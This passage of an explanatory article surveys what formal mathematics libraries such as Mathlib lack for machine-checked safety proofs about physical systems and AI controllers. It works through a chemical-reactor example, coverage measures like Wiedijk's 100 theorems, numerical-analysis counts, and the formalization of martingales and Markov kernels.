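# Gaps in formalized mathematics libraries for specifying physical systems and AI behavior

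## What would a formal proof about a real system need from a mathematics library?

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, with the definitions, theorems and proof all written in a formal language. Widely used ones include Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians have used proof assistants to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, and engineers have used them to verify a programming language and privacy software. Some AI safety researchers want to prove that an AI system, or a machine it controls, will stay safe in the physical world. Such a proof needs formal versions of the mathematics of heat, motion, probability and rounding error. Proof assistants' libraries come mostly from pure mathematics, so some of this material may be missing or may exist in a form engineers cannot use.

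### Kernels, axioms and libraries

A Lean user writes a proof mostly as a series of tactics, commands that each reduce what remains to be shown. Tactics can be elaborate and contain bugs, but each has to produce a piece of proof in Lean's core logic, and the kernel, a small separate part of the program, checks that proof. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

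Every proof rests on axioms, statements that the logic accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones: two propositions that imply each other count as equal, one may pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one may treat equivalent objects as identical. Users can add their own, but the Lean manual warns that an added axiom can make false propositions provable and that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. Readers can see any added axioms by running `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

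A mathematics library is a collection of definitions and proved theorems that later proofs can cite. The main one for Lean is Mathlib, which has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website. If a proof needs a theorem that no library contains, its author has to either prove the theorem from what is available or assume it, as an axiom or as a condition in the statement being proved. Assuming it is quick, but readers then have to take the missing mathematics on trust.

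Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, an introduction to Lean for control engineers, prove that a very simple system never leaves an interval. With the names changed to suit a heated tank, their definition and theorem look like this:

```lean
-- how far the temperature is from its target after k minutes
def deviation (a d₀ : ℝ) : ℕ → ℝ
  | 0     => d₀
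  | k + 1 => a * deviation a d₀ k

theorem stays_within (a d₀ r : ℝ)
    (ha : |a| ≤ 1) (h₀ : |d₀| ≤ r) :
    ∀ k, |deviation a d₀ k| ≤ r := by
  sorry
```

The definition takes two real numbers, `a` and `d₀`, and returns the deviation at each whole minute. The deviation is `d₀` at minute 0 and is multiplied by `a` every minute after that. The theorem's hypotheses are that `a` lies between −1 and 1 (`ha`) and that the tank starts within `r` degrees of its target (`h₀`). The conclusion, after the last colon, is that the tank is within `r` degrees of its target at every minute `k`. `sorry` stands where the proof should go. Lean accepts it with a warning, and `#print axioms` then reports an extra axiom. Mejari and colleagues recommend starting this way because Lean can confirm that the statement is well formed before anyone tries to prove it. The real proof is a short induction. The bound holds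 at minute 0 by hypothesis, and multiplying the deviation by a number of size at most 1 cannot make it larger.

### What the kernel cannot check

If someone fills in the proof and the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. The kernel cannot check whether `deviation` describes any actual tank. This is a question of statement fidelity, which a formal statement and its definitions have if they mean what their author intended.

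Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, gives a toy example of a library that defines `IsPrime p` to mean that `p` is prime and greater than 3. The theorem that every number satisfying `IsPrime` leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6 is then correct. A reader who assumes `IsPrime` means "prime" will wrongly conclude that the theorem applies to 2 and 3, and will misread every later result that uses `IsPrime` in the same way.

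Real cases are common. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers on 13 variants of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers raised 4,833 findings, and a machine could certify 398 of them as faults, for instance by finding numbers that refute the theorem. These counts don't give error rates, because the variants overlap and many of the other findings may be false alarms. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its formal version omitted the second part. Another problem had contradictory hypotheses, so anything followed from them. The tank theorem has a harmless version of this fault, because no tank satisfies `h₀` if `r` is negative, and the theorem is then true but applies to nothing.

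Mathlib's conventions can also lead people to misstate a theorem. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so division by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 gives 0, and 2 − 3 gives 0 in the natural numbers. Someone who doesn't know this may leave out a necessary hypothesis and prove a theorem about the wrong function. Even the strictest checking procedure in the Lean manual, which replays the proof where possibly malicious code can't affect it, assumes that the theorem was stated correctly.

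How much work the inspection takes depends on the theorem. Guu points out that Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only positive integers, addition, powers and equality, so a reader can check its formal statement quickly. The Moonshine statement, which links an enormous finite group called the Monster to a function from number theory, also takes only a few lines of Lean, but its symbols rely on definitions spread over two large code repositories. Claims about physical machines are more like the Moonshine statement, because words like "temperature", "solution" and "probability" each depend on many other definitions. A library's definitions therefore matter to a safety proof as much as its theorems do.

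### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety argument of this kind into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. These definitions don't depend on the merits of the research programme built on them.

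An appendix to the paper makes them precise. A policy is a rule that chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. If the set has a single member, the model is in effect a transition kernel, a function that gives the probability distribution of what comes next for each state (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). A larger set represents uncertainty about which distribution is right. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system is considered guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a range fixed beforehand.

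Their main definition adds that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The guarantee may be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. A mathematics library matters most when the guarantee is a formal proof.

### A reactor and one sentence about it

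Take a chemical reactor, a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat. A neural network reads a temperature sensor and sets the flow of coolant. The owner wants a proof of this sentence: over the next 24 hours, with probability at least 0.999999, the temperature does not exceed a given limit. In symbols,

$$\Pr\big[\,T(t,z) \le T_{\max}\ \text{for all } t\in[0,24\,\mathrm{h}]\ \text{and all points } z \text{ in the tank}\,\big]\ \ge\ 0.999999.$$

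This specification is relatively easy to write because it mentions a single measurable quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues note that control engineers routinely write such specifications, whereas nobody knows quite how to formalize "never gives harmful advice". The difficulty here is in the underlying mathematics.

Start with $T(t,z)$. Temperature differs from point to point, since the steel wall is cooler on the coolant side and pockets of the mixture may run hot. The simplest law for this is the heat equation,

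$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \alpha\left(\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial y^2}+\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial z^2}\right) + q,$$

where α measures how readily heat spreads and $q$ is the heat that the reaction releases at that point. It is a partial differential equation, one that involves rates of change in several variables at once. To use it, a proof needs theorems that a solution exists, that there is only one, and that it stays below some bound.

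Engineers often avoid all this by assuming perfect stirring, so that the whole tank has one temperature. The equations then become ordinary differential equations, which involve rates of change in time only. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) uses a standard reactor of this type, in a version that advances in time steps. The differential equations behind it, in scaled units, are

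$$\dot c = \frac{1-c}{\theta} - k\,c\,e^{-M/T},\qquad \dot T = \frac{T_f-T}{\theta} + k\,c\,e^{-M/T} - \gamma\,u\,(T-T_c).$$

Here $c$ is a concentration, $T$ the temperature and $u$ the coolant flow. The terms with θ describe material flowing through the tank. The term $k\,c\,e^{-M/T}$ is the reaction, which uses up $c$, releases heat and speeds up as $T$ rises. The last term is the cooling. The danger is that a hotter tank reacts faster, which makes it hotter still. The reaction term also causes a problem when it is formalized. On paper it goes to 0 as $T$ approaches 0, but in Mathlib $M/0$ is 0 and $e^0$ is 1, so at exactly $T=0$ the term equals $k\,c$, the full reaction rate. A hypothesis that $T$ is positive removes the problem, but whoever formalizes the model has to remember to include it.

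The symbol Pr requires random processes, which are families of random quantities indexed by time. Sensor noise is one, and because the controller reacts to the sensor, the temperature is one too. The event inside the brackets also needs care, because probability theory combines countably many events at a time and a day contains uncountably many instants. The usual solution is to prove that temperature varies continuously, after which it is enough to look at a countable set of times, such as the rational ones.

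Mejari and colleagues show how easily a proof about noise goes slightly wrong. They formalized a textbook lemma on recovering the underlying noise from a measured disturbance. Lean required a justification for a step that reorders an infinite double sum, and they found that the step can fail. For example, if the noise is $e(t)=2^{-t}$ over all past and future times and the disturbance is $e(t)-\tfrac12 e(t-1)$, the disturbance is always zero, so the filter in the lemma returns zero instead of $e(t)$. The lemma holds with probability one, but not for every possible noise sequence. That is good enough for the reactor, since an event of probability zero does not affect the one-in-a-million bound, but the formal statement must include the qualifier "with probability one".

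The controller reads the sensor, sets the valve, holds that setting for, say, a second, and reads again. This makes the whole a hybrid system, meaning one that follows differential equations but changes abruptly at certain moments. A theorem about the temperature at the moments of measurement does not rule out a higher peak between them. If the temperature can rise by at most $\rho$ degrees per second and the controller acts every $h$ seconds, the proof needs a safety margin of $\rho h$ degrees, and it must also show that $\rho$ is a valid bound. Real clocks also drift, so $h$ is not exactly constant. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that verification methods have usually assumed a fixed control frequency, while the frequency of real systems fluctuates.

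The network itself is a composition of simple functions with a great many numerical weights. One approach is to make it imitate a controller that already has a safety proof. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do this with a controller that repeatedly solves an optimization problem to plan ahead. They suppose that the network's output differs from the original's by at most ε. That error acts as a disturbance on the state of size at most $L_u\varepsilon$, where $L_u$ bounds how strongly the system responds to its input. After $n$ steps the real state can be off from the predicted one by at most

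$$\frac{L_x^n-1}{L_x-1}\,L_u\,\varepsilon,$$

where $L_x$ bounds how fast nearby states move apart. With $L_x=1.1$ the fraction is about 16 after ten steps. The planner keeps that far away from the limits, and its guarantees then pass to the network. They tested the method in simulation on a four-dimensional stirred-tank reactor. The proof is on paper, in discrete time, for disturbances with a hard bound, so it covers only part of the sentence above. To formalize it one would need Lipschitz bounds (the constants $L$), stability theory, and facts about how the solution of an optimization problem changes with its data.

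A proof about one finished network can treat the weights as given numbers. Proving that training will produce a safe network is harder and requires optimization and learning theory. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) starts a network from a control law that is optimal for a simplified linear model, then improves it by trial and error. The researchers expect the controller to get no worse on average but concede that this is not a full guarantee.

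The theorems are about real numbers, but the chip running the network uses floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and rounds most results. The same ε can include the rounding error, but only after someone proves a bound on that error through every layer of the network. The program around the network also matters. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on kirancodes.me, a programmer had an AI agent attack a compression program whose core algorithms had machine-checked proofs. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but it had found a crash in an unverified file reader and a memory error in the runtime system that every Lean program uses.

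Finally, a proof that a system is safe with probability 0.999999 needs a bound on errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day, so to reach 0.999999 over a day, ε has to be below about 1.16 × 10⁻¹¹, or one wrong step in some 2,700 years of operation. This assumes the policy is certain to be safe in the model. A bound this small has to come from further mathematics about the model, with its own assumptions, because observing a reactor for a while can't establish it.

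### Four coverage statuses

For most purposes, four coverage statuses are enough to classify a definition or theorem from any of these areas.

- In Mathlib. The result is in the main library, under common conventions, and anyone who imports Mathlib can cite it.
- In a downstream library. A separate public project that imports Mathlib has the result, but Mathlib does not. Mejari and colleagues list several such projects for control theory, most of them from 2026.
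- Only in another proof assistant. Cohen and Rouhling proved LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard tool for showing that a system settles down, in Rocq in 2017. A Lean user cannot import a Rocq proof. Unless someone has redone the work in Lean, it has to be done again.
- Not found anywhere. A search of public libraries and papers turned up nothing.

Using downstream libraries is harder than using Mathlib alone, because two downstream projects may define the same object differently or depend on different versions of Lean. To connect two repositories that described one algebra in different coordinates, Guu had to move one of them to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib and then prove that the two descriptions matched. A reactor proof that takes its differential equations from one project and its random processes from another could require the same work.

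Failing to find a formalization does not prove that none exists, because a search can miss private work and the status can change within weeks. Mejari and colleagues knew of no earlier formalization in system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measured data. They formalized part of the field themselves and put the result in a public repository.

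## How much mathematics does Mathlib cover, and what do the usual measures count?

Mathlib covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree, and every theorem on the best-known list of 100 famous theorems now has a machine-checked proof in at least one proof assistant. An engineer who wants to prove something about a reactor learns little from either fact. Only about 17 of the 100 theorems would be directly useful for that purpose, and a recent search of Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems found 13 about the errors of numerical methods.

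### Size

The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page gives 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, written by 588 contributors. The community's *2021 the bottom line* gives 24,861 definitions and 72,847 theorems at the end of 2021, so the number of theorems has since tripled.

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, about 182,000, for Mathlib as of 7 October 2026. This is a count of the lines of source code that begin a theorem or lemma, so it misses theorems that Lean generates automatically, which probably explains most of the difference. Mathlib has many of these because one command turns a theorem about multiplication into the matching theorem about addition.

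Both figures are poor measures of Mathlib's coverage, because a one-line fact about subtraction counts as much as the fundamental theorem of calculus, and a single textbook theorem may need dozens of small lemmas. The distribution across subjects matters more. Mathlib sorts its files into folders by subject, such as algebra, category theory, number theory, topology, analysis and probability, and most of it is pure mathematics. Fountoulakis and colleagues counted 13 theorems in numerical analysis and another 104 (about 0.06% of the library) on matrix algorithms in exact arithmetic.

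### Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems

*Formalizing 100 Theorems* (Wiedijk, 2026) is the page people cite most often when they compare proof assistants. Freek Wiedijk has kept it for about twenty years, recording which of 100 theorems have been formalized and in which systems. The theorems come from "The Hundred Greatest Theorems", a 1999 list by Paul and Jack Abad. According to a set of slides on the ACL2 prover, also titled *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, the Abads' criteria were the theorem's place in the literature, the quality of its proof and the unexpectedness of the result, so usefulness in engineering was not a criterion.

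A theorem counts as done once someone has proved it in any one system. The criteria for what counts as a proof are loose, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled Wiedijk telling him that this was deliberate, because Wiedijk did not want to reject anyone's work on a technicality. Buzzard also recalled, without checking, that the Isabelle entry for the Pythagorean theorem defines the distance between two points as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which leaves almost nothing to prove. Joseph Myers, another Mathlib contributor, pointed out that "the isoperimetric theorem" could mean a result about curves in the plane or one about surfaces in any number of dimensions.

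Fermat's Last Theorem was the last open entry on Wiedijk's page. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalized a complete proof in Lean. Fountoulakis and colleagues report that the work took eleven days and was largely autonomous. Anthropic's proof follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original argument. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, has been working on a more modern proof. In *FLT* (2026), on his Xena blog, he congratulated Anthropic and wrote that its proof "wraps up this 20-year-old benchmark". Wiedijk's page, last changed on 1 November 2026, now gives the completed fraction as 100%.

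That figure is for all systems together. Totals for single systems are older and come from several places:

| System | April 2020 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 29 | 82 (November 2025), at least 89 (November 2026) |
| HOL Light | 86 | 87 (2023), at least 89 (November 2026) |
| Isabelle | 83 | 89 (2023) |
| Rocq | 70 | at least 74 (November 2026) |
| Metamath | 74 | at least 74 |
| Mizar | 69 | 71 (June 2025) |
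| ACL2 | 18 | 44 (2023) |

The 2020 column is from David A. Wheeler's page on Metamath, where he remarks that people use the list to judge proof systems, "rightly or wrongly". The 2023 totals are from the ACL2 slides, and the Mizar total is from Mizar's own page. Lean's 82 comes from a stored copy of the community page *Missing theorems from Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems*, which listed 18. The "at least" figures for November 2026 are inferred from Wiedijk's page, which orders the systems by how many of the 100 they have. He now puts Lean first, HOL Light second, Isabelle third and Rocq fourth, ahead of Metamath. Isabelle had 89 in 2023, so Lean and HOL Light must have at least that many.

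Lean's total is also larger than Mathlib's. In the chat thread *Remaining 100 theorems* (Commelin, 2024), Alex Kontorovich asked whether the prime number theorem could go on the Lean list before it was clean enough for Mathlib. Johan Commelin answered that the metric was "formalized in Lean", since otherwise the independence of the continuum hypothesis, which is in a separate project, would not count. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in an Anthropic repository. The Brouwer fixed-point theorem was already credited to Lean in 2024, but its proof was in Lean 3, an older version of the language whose files Lean 4 cannot import. In terms of the four coverage statuses, a tick next to "Lean" can mean that a theorem is in Mathlib, in a separate project, or in code that current users cannot import.

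Mathlib's developers do not take the list very seriously. When someone noticed in 2024 that Lean was about to pass Rocq (then Coq), Patrick Massot asked people not to brag about "a non-event about an absurd list". Lean then lacked 20 of the 100, many of them in elementary plane geometry, and Commelin took this as a sign that the list was "quite disconnected from modern maths".

### How many of the 100 would a safety proof use?

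The reactor argument would cite 17 of the 100 theorems on the list, or direct generalizations of them. The argument includes the heat equation, the perfectly stirred version, the sensor noise, the controller and the error bounds.

| What the proof has to do | Theorems on the list |
|---|---|
| Bound errors and distances | triangle inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, mean value theorem, Taylor's theorem, sum of a geometric series |
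| Handle differential equations | fundamental theorem of calculus, intermediate value theorem, Fourier series, Green's theorem |
| Analyse a linear controller | fundamental theorem of algebra, Cayley–Hamilton theorem |
| Handle chance | Lebesgue measure and integration, laws of large numbers, central limit theorem, fair games theorem, denumerability of the rationals |
| Argue step by step | mathematical induction |

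Some of these theorems have obvious uses. The intermediate value theorem implies that a continuously varying temperature cannot pass the limit without first equaling it. The geometric series gives the fraction in the formula for how far the neural network's errors can push the state after $n$ steps. The rationals are the countable set of times to check. The fair games theorem, by which no rule for when to stop playing makes a fair game profitable, belongs to the theory used to bound the chance that a random quantity ever crosses a threshold.

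Another 15 are borderline, because they might help in a proof about some machine, but the proof could usually do without them or replace them with a few lines of algebra. They are the Pythagorean theorem, the area of a circle, De Moivre's theorem, the divergence of the harmonic series, the Brouwer fixed-point theorem, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the binomial theorem, the formula for combinations, L'Hôpital's rule, the sum of an arithmetic series, Stirling's formula, the law of cosines, inclusion–exclusion, Cramer's rule and Descartes' rule of signs.

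The remaining 68 have no plausible use. About two dozen are number theory, and most of the others are plane geometry, combinatorial puzzles, logic, or formulas for solving equations.

This classification is a judgement, and another reader would sort a few theorems differently. The central limit theorem, for example, may not belong among the 17, because it describes the limit as the number of trials grows, and a one-in-a-million guarantee needs a bound that holds for a fixed number of trials. But even if all 15 borderline cases are counted as relevant, two thirds of the list is irrelevant to the reactor.

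The 17 relevant theorems are also the easy ones. In November 2025 Lean still lacked 18 of the 100 theorems on Wiedijk's list, and only two of those, Green's theorem and the central limit theorem, are among the 17. Wiedijk now lists a Lean proof of Green's theorem. So most of the work that took Lean from 82 towards 100 added nothing an engineer needs.

A bigger problem is that none of the Abads' 100 theorems is about whether a differential equation has a solution, a controlled system settles down, or rounding errors stay small. In January 2020 Mathlib gained a proof that solutions of ordinary differential equations are unique, and in November 2021 it gained a proof that they exist. Both are far more useful for the reactor than Fermat's Last Theorem, but neither raised Lean's score. Wiedijk also keeps a list of about forty theorems that people have complained are missing from the 100. It includes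 Stokes' theorem and the Black–Scholes formula from finance, but nothing on control, numerical error or the existence of solutions to differential equations.

### Lists from Wikipedia and the French curriculum

Wiedijk has since started a larger list, the 1000+ theorems project. According to the Lean community's *1000+ theorems* page, it tracks how many of Wikipedia's named theorems have been formalized in each proof assistant. The items come from Wikipedia's "List of theorems", so Wikipedia's editors in effect choose them. An early copy of the Lean page, from about December 2024, listed 37 as formalized in Lean. This was too low even then, because a bug made the page skip any theorem whose entry did not name an author, and contributors had only begun to fill in the entries.

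Mathlib contributors discussed the weaknesses of this source in *1000-plus theorems project*, a thread that Bailey (2024) started. Myers noted that the list favours results with a short name and their own Wikipedia article, and that it omits the Poincaré conjecture because the name doesn't contain the word "theorem". Alex Meiburg found that Markov's inequality was missing for a similar reason. Markov's inequality matters for safety proofs because it is the simplest way to turn an average into a bound on a probability.

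Meiburg also doubted whether some of the theorems belonged on the list. He argued that Carnot's theorem in thermodynamics, the adiabatic theorem in quantum mechanics and the Buckingham π theorem on physical units all depend on a large context of what is physically sensible. Myers then called them irrelevant and proposed a list of exclusions. Their reasons were fair, because a theorem about heat engines cannot be stated exactly until someone defines a heat engine. But an index with those exclusions would omit the kind of statement that makes up a proof about a reactor. Another problem is that the universal approximation theorem for neural networks is a family of theorems, one for each type of network, so readers would learn very little from a single tick beside it. Similarly, the article on the Sobolev inequality, a basic tool for partial differential equations, contains at least eight named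 theorems.

A group working on quantum computing has published its own list, *Top 100 Quantum Theorems*, which it modelled on Wiedijk's and describes as "equally arbitrary, of course".

Mathlib also keeps a list of undergraduate topics, and the entries without a Lean counterpart make up its list of missing undergraduate mathematics. In the thread *Wikipedia* (Zibrowius, 2022), Anne Baanen explained that the topics come from the French curriculum and suggested using the list to compare Mathlib with the library of the Mizar system. An entry counts when Mathlib itself has the material, so this score measures Mathlib's own coverage. Commelin called the list "very well-defined".

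The list has nearly stopped being informative, though. Mario Carneiro argued in 2024 that a benchmark is useful when it is 20% complete and much less useful above 90%. He also thought that other communities would see the list as biased towards Lean, whose users had been working through it for years. Other proof assistants had not adopted it, so it can't be used to compare them. A high score means that Mathlib could support most of a bachelor's degree in mathematics as taught in France. Specifying the reactor requires some of that mathematics, along with a good deal that engineers learn elsewhere.

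### Counting by keyword

Fountoulakis and colleagues took the opposite approach. They started from one field, numerical analysis, and looked for theorems about finite precision, conditioning (how much a small change in a problem's data changes its answer), stability, or the convergence of numerical methods. They ran keyword searches and read the hits one by one.

| Collection | What they counted | Total | Numerical methods | Share |
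|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | theorems and lemmas | about 182,000 | 13 | 0.007% |
| Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs | entries | 1,040 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Coq and Rocq | released packages | 593 | 19 | 3.2% |
| Four Lean benchmarks | problems | 7,091 | 1 | 0.014% |

All 13 Mathlib theorems are in two files. One contains an experimental model of floating-point numbers, and the other contains a proof of an error bound for the trapezoidal rule, which approximates an integral by adding up the areas of thin trapezoids. The Isabelle and Rocq work is mostly on floating-point and interval arithmetic, and the researchers found nothing in the Isabelle archive on rounding errors in linear algebra. The benchmarks (miniF2F, PutnamBench, ProofNet and FormalMATH) are sets of problems for testing AI provers. The only numerical problem in them is to carry out three steps of gradient descent in exact arithmetic,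 so an AI system's score on these benchmarks is almost no evidence of how it would do on numerical analysis.

The shares in the last column are not comparable, because a single archive entry or package can contain hundreds of theorems. Rocq's 3.2%, for example, does not mean that Rocq has 450 times as much numerical analysis as Mathlib. The table does support the conclusion that the field is small in every system and that most of what exists is outside Mathlib.

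Reading the hits removes false matches, and there must be plenty, since "stable" in Mathlib usually describes a property that survives some algebraic operation. The count still leaves out any theorem that the search missed. The category is also narrow. Mathlib has had the Banach fixed-point theorem since 2018. By this theorem, repeatedly applying a contraction, a map that brings points closer together by a fixed factor, always leads to the same point. Proofs that iterative solvers converge often rely on it. Neither this theorem nor Taylor's theorem, the usual source of error bounds for finite-step approximations, is in the two files, so neither is among the 13. The count covers finished results about numerical methods, and Mathlib has more of the ingredients for them than the count suggests.

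The Mathlib figure also leaves out downstream libraries. The researchers are building one of these in Lean, which gives them a reason to stress the gap. They searched GitHub and found 12,523 public repositories created between January 2024 and September 2026 that mention Lean 4 or Mathlib. Of these, 140 mention Lean 4 together with floating point, rounding error, numerical analysis or numerical linear algebra, and 479 mention either Lean 4 or Mathlib together with one of those topics. The searches covered only names, descriptions and introductory files. Nobody checked the contents, and coding agents generated some of the repositories. The survey covers only numerical analysis, so it gives no figures for random processes, control or partial differential equations.

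### What an expert thought was missing in 2024

Yury Kudryashov, a mathematician then at Texas A&M University and one of Mathlib's main authors in analysis, gave a seminar talk in February 2024 on the gaps he saw in the library. His slides, *What's missing in Mathlib?* (2024), are an expert's wish list and don't give a coverage percentage, but parts of them are more relevant to the reactor than anything on the lists of famous theorems.

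For ordinary differential equations, he listed Peano's theorem, which guarantees a solution when the right-hand side is merely continuous. The existence theorem Mathlib already had assumes more. He also listed two theorems about how a system behaves near a resting point, the Hartman–Grobman theorem and the stable manifold theorem. The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives a condition on the linearized system under which the true system behaves near that point like its linear approximation, which control engineers usually work with. His list also included the Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem on partial differential equations, the residue theorem of complex analysis, several fixed-point theorems, and most of the theory of differential forms.

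A missing definition can delay the theorems that depend on it, as happened with differential forms in Mathlib. In November 2024 Sébastien Gouëzel explained in Commelin's thread why Lean had no proof of Green's theorem. He regarded it as a special case of Stokes' theorem, which Mathlib lacked because it had no differential forms. Two years later Lean has Green's theorem, so at least that part of Kudryashov's account is out of date.

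Several of his slides covered problems that a count of theorems would not reveal. Lean's tactic for proving that a quantity is positive could not show that $-x^2<0$ when $x\ne0$. No tactic worked out the asymptotic behaviour of a function, and he pointed to Isabelle as a model for one. Mathlib's definition of a derivative required a norm (a measure of size), so users had to choose one before they could differentiate a function of a matrix. People formalizing controllers often run into such problems because the equations contain many matrices and the proofs require many small inequalities.

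Kudryashov works on dynamical systems, and his selection reflects that. Two slides are about maps of a circle to itself, and none are about probability, numerical methods or control.

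## Which random processes can be specified and reasoned about?

Kudryashov's slides listed no gaps in probability. Mathlib now has most of the basics for discrete-time processes, including a theorem that builds a process from its transition kernels. Brownian motion and the calculus built on it are in downstream libraries from 2025 and 2026. Decision processes, in which someone chooses an action at each step, are further along in Isabelle than in Lean. A reactor proof might also need a theory of control under continuous noise, or of processes whose probabilities are themselves uncertain, but very little of either exists in any proof assistant.

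### Information and fair games

Probability theory starts from a set Ω of outcomes. For the reactor, an outcome is a complete record of everything random that happens during the day. A σ-algebra is a collection of subsets of Ω, called events, that is closed under complements and countable unions. A probability measure P assigns each event a number, with P(Ω) = 1 and the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events equal to the sum of their probabilities. A random variable, such as the temperature at noon, is a measurable function on Ω, meaning that for any interval, the outcomes that give a value in that interval form an event. Its expectation is its integral with respect to P.

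A smaller σ-algebra $\mathcal B$ inside the full one represents partial information. The conditional expectation of $f$ given $\mathcal B$ is an integrable function $g$, measurable with respect to $\mathcal B$, with

$$\int_s g\,dP=\int_s f\,dP\quad\text{for every } s\in\mathcal B.$$

If $\mathcal B$ records only whether the coolant pump is running, $g$ takes two values: the average of $f$ over the outcomes where the pump is running, and its average over the rest. *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying and Degenne, 2022) describes how conditional expectation was added to Mathlib. The Lean function returns 0 if $f$ isn't integrable, so anyone who forgets that hypothesis may be reasoning about the zero function.

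A filtration is a growing sequence of σ-algebras $\mathcal F_0\subseteq\mathcal F_1\subseteq\dots$, where $\mathcal F_i$ contains the events whose occurrence an observer can determine by time $i$. A process is adapted if its value at each time depends only on what the observer knows by then. An adapted, integrable process $f$ is a martingale if the conditional expectation of $f_n$ given $\mathcal F_i$ equals $f_i$ whenever $i\le n$. The standard example is the winnings of someone who bets on fair coin flips. A submartingale requires only that this conditional expectation be at least $f_i$, so the game can favour the player.

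Doob's almost-everywhere convergence theorem covers any submartingale for which the integrals of $|f_n|$ stay below one fixed bound. With probability one, such a process converges to an integrable limit. The textbook proof counts upcrossings. If a sequence neither converges nor runs off to infinity, it must cross some interval $[a,b]$ with rational endpoints from below to above infinitely often. Someone who buys whenever the process is below $a$ and sells above $b$ earns at least $b-a$ per crossing, and this limits the expected number of crossings by time $n$:

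$$(b-a)\,\mathbb E[\text{crossings}]\le\mathbb E[\max(f_n-a,0)].$$

The right-hand side is bounded in $n$, so the number of crossings is finite with probability one. There are only countably many rational intervals, so with probability one this holds for all of them at once.

Convergence of this kind does not imply convergence in average. If a gambler starts with 1 and bets everything on each fair coin flip, the expected fortune stays at 1, but the fortune itself tends to 0. By Doob's $L^1$ theorem, a martingale $(f_n)$ converges in average exactly when it is uniformly integrable (roughly, very large values contribute almost nothing to the expectation), or equivalently, when the $f_n$ are the conditional expectations of a single variable $f$. The project's roughly 9,200 lines are all in Mathlib.

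A safety proof would probably use another of its results, Doob's maximal inequality. For a non-negative submartingale, the chance that $f$ reaches λ at any time up to $n$ is at most $\mathbb E[f_n]/\lambda$. If the temperature drifts up or down by 0.001 degrees each second, on a fair coin flip, the squared drift is a submartingale with mean 0.0864 after 86,400 seconds. The chance of ever drifting $L$ degrees within a day is therefore at most $0.0864/L^2$. This bound falls below one in a million only when $L$ is above about 294 degrees, which is too large to be useful. Applying the same inequality to an exponential of the drift lowers $L$ to about 1.6 degrees, but this requires one of the concentration inequalities also used in learning theory.

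### Building a process from its transition kernels

*Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives an example of a transition kernel in which tomorrow's weather is good with probability 0.8 if today's is good and 0.4 if today's is bad. Composing the kernel with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead, so the probability of good weather two days after a good day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. In general, a kernel from $X$ to $Y$ sends each $x$ to a measure on $Y$ such that, for every measurable $B\subseteq Y$, the measure of $B$ is a measurable function of $x$. In Mathlib, a Markov kernel is a kernel whose measures are all probability measures.

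A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the distribution of the next state, given the whole past, is $\kappa(X_n)$ for a fixed kernel κ. Given κ and a starting state, one would like to know that such a sequence exists. For ten steps it is enough to compose kernels ten times. For an infinite sequence one needs the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, and Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, explains the construction:

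1. For each time $n$, take a kernel $\kappa_n$ that sends the whole history $(x_0,\dots,x_n)$ to a distribution for $x_{n+1}$. Because it sees the whole history, a controller with memory fits too.
2. Compose these to get, for any history up to time $a$, the distribution of the path up to any later time $b$.
3. Check consistency. The distribution up to time $c$, with everything after $b$ forgotten, has to be the distribution up to $b$.
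4. Every event that depends on finitely many times now has a probability.
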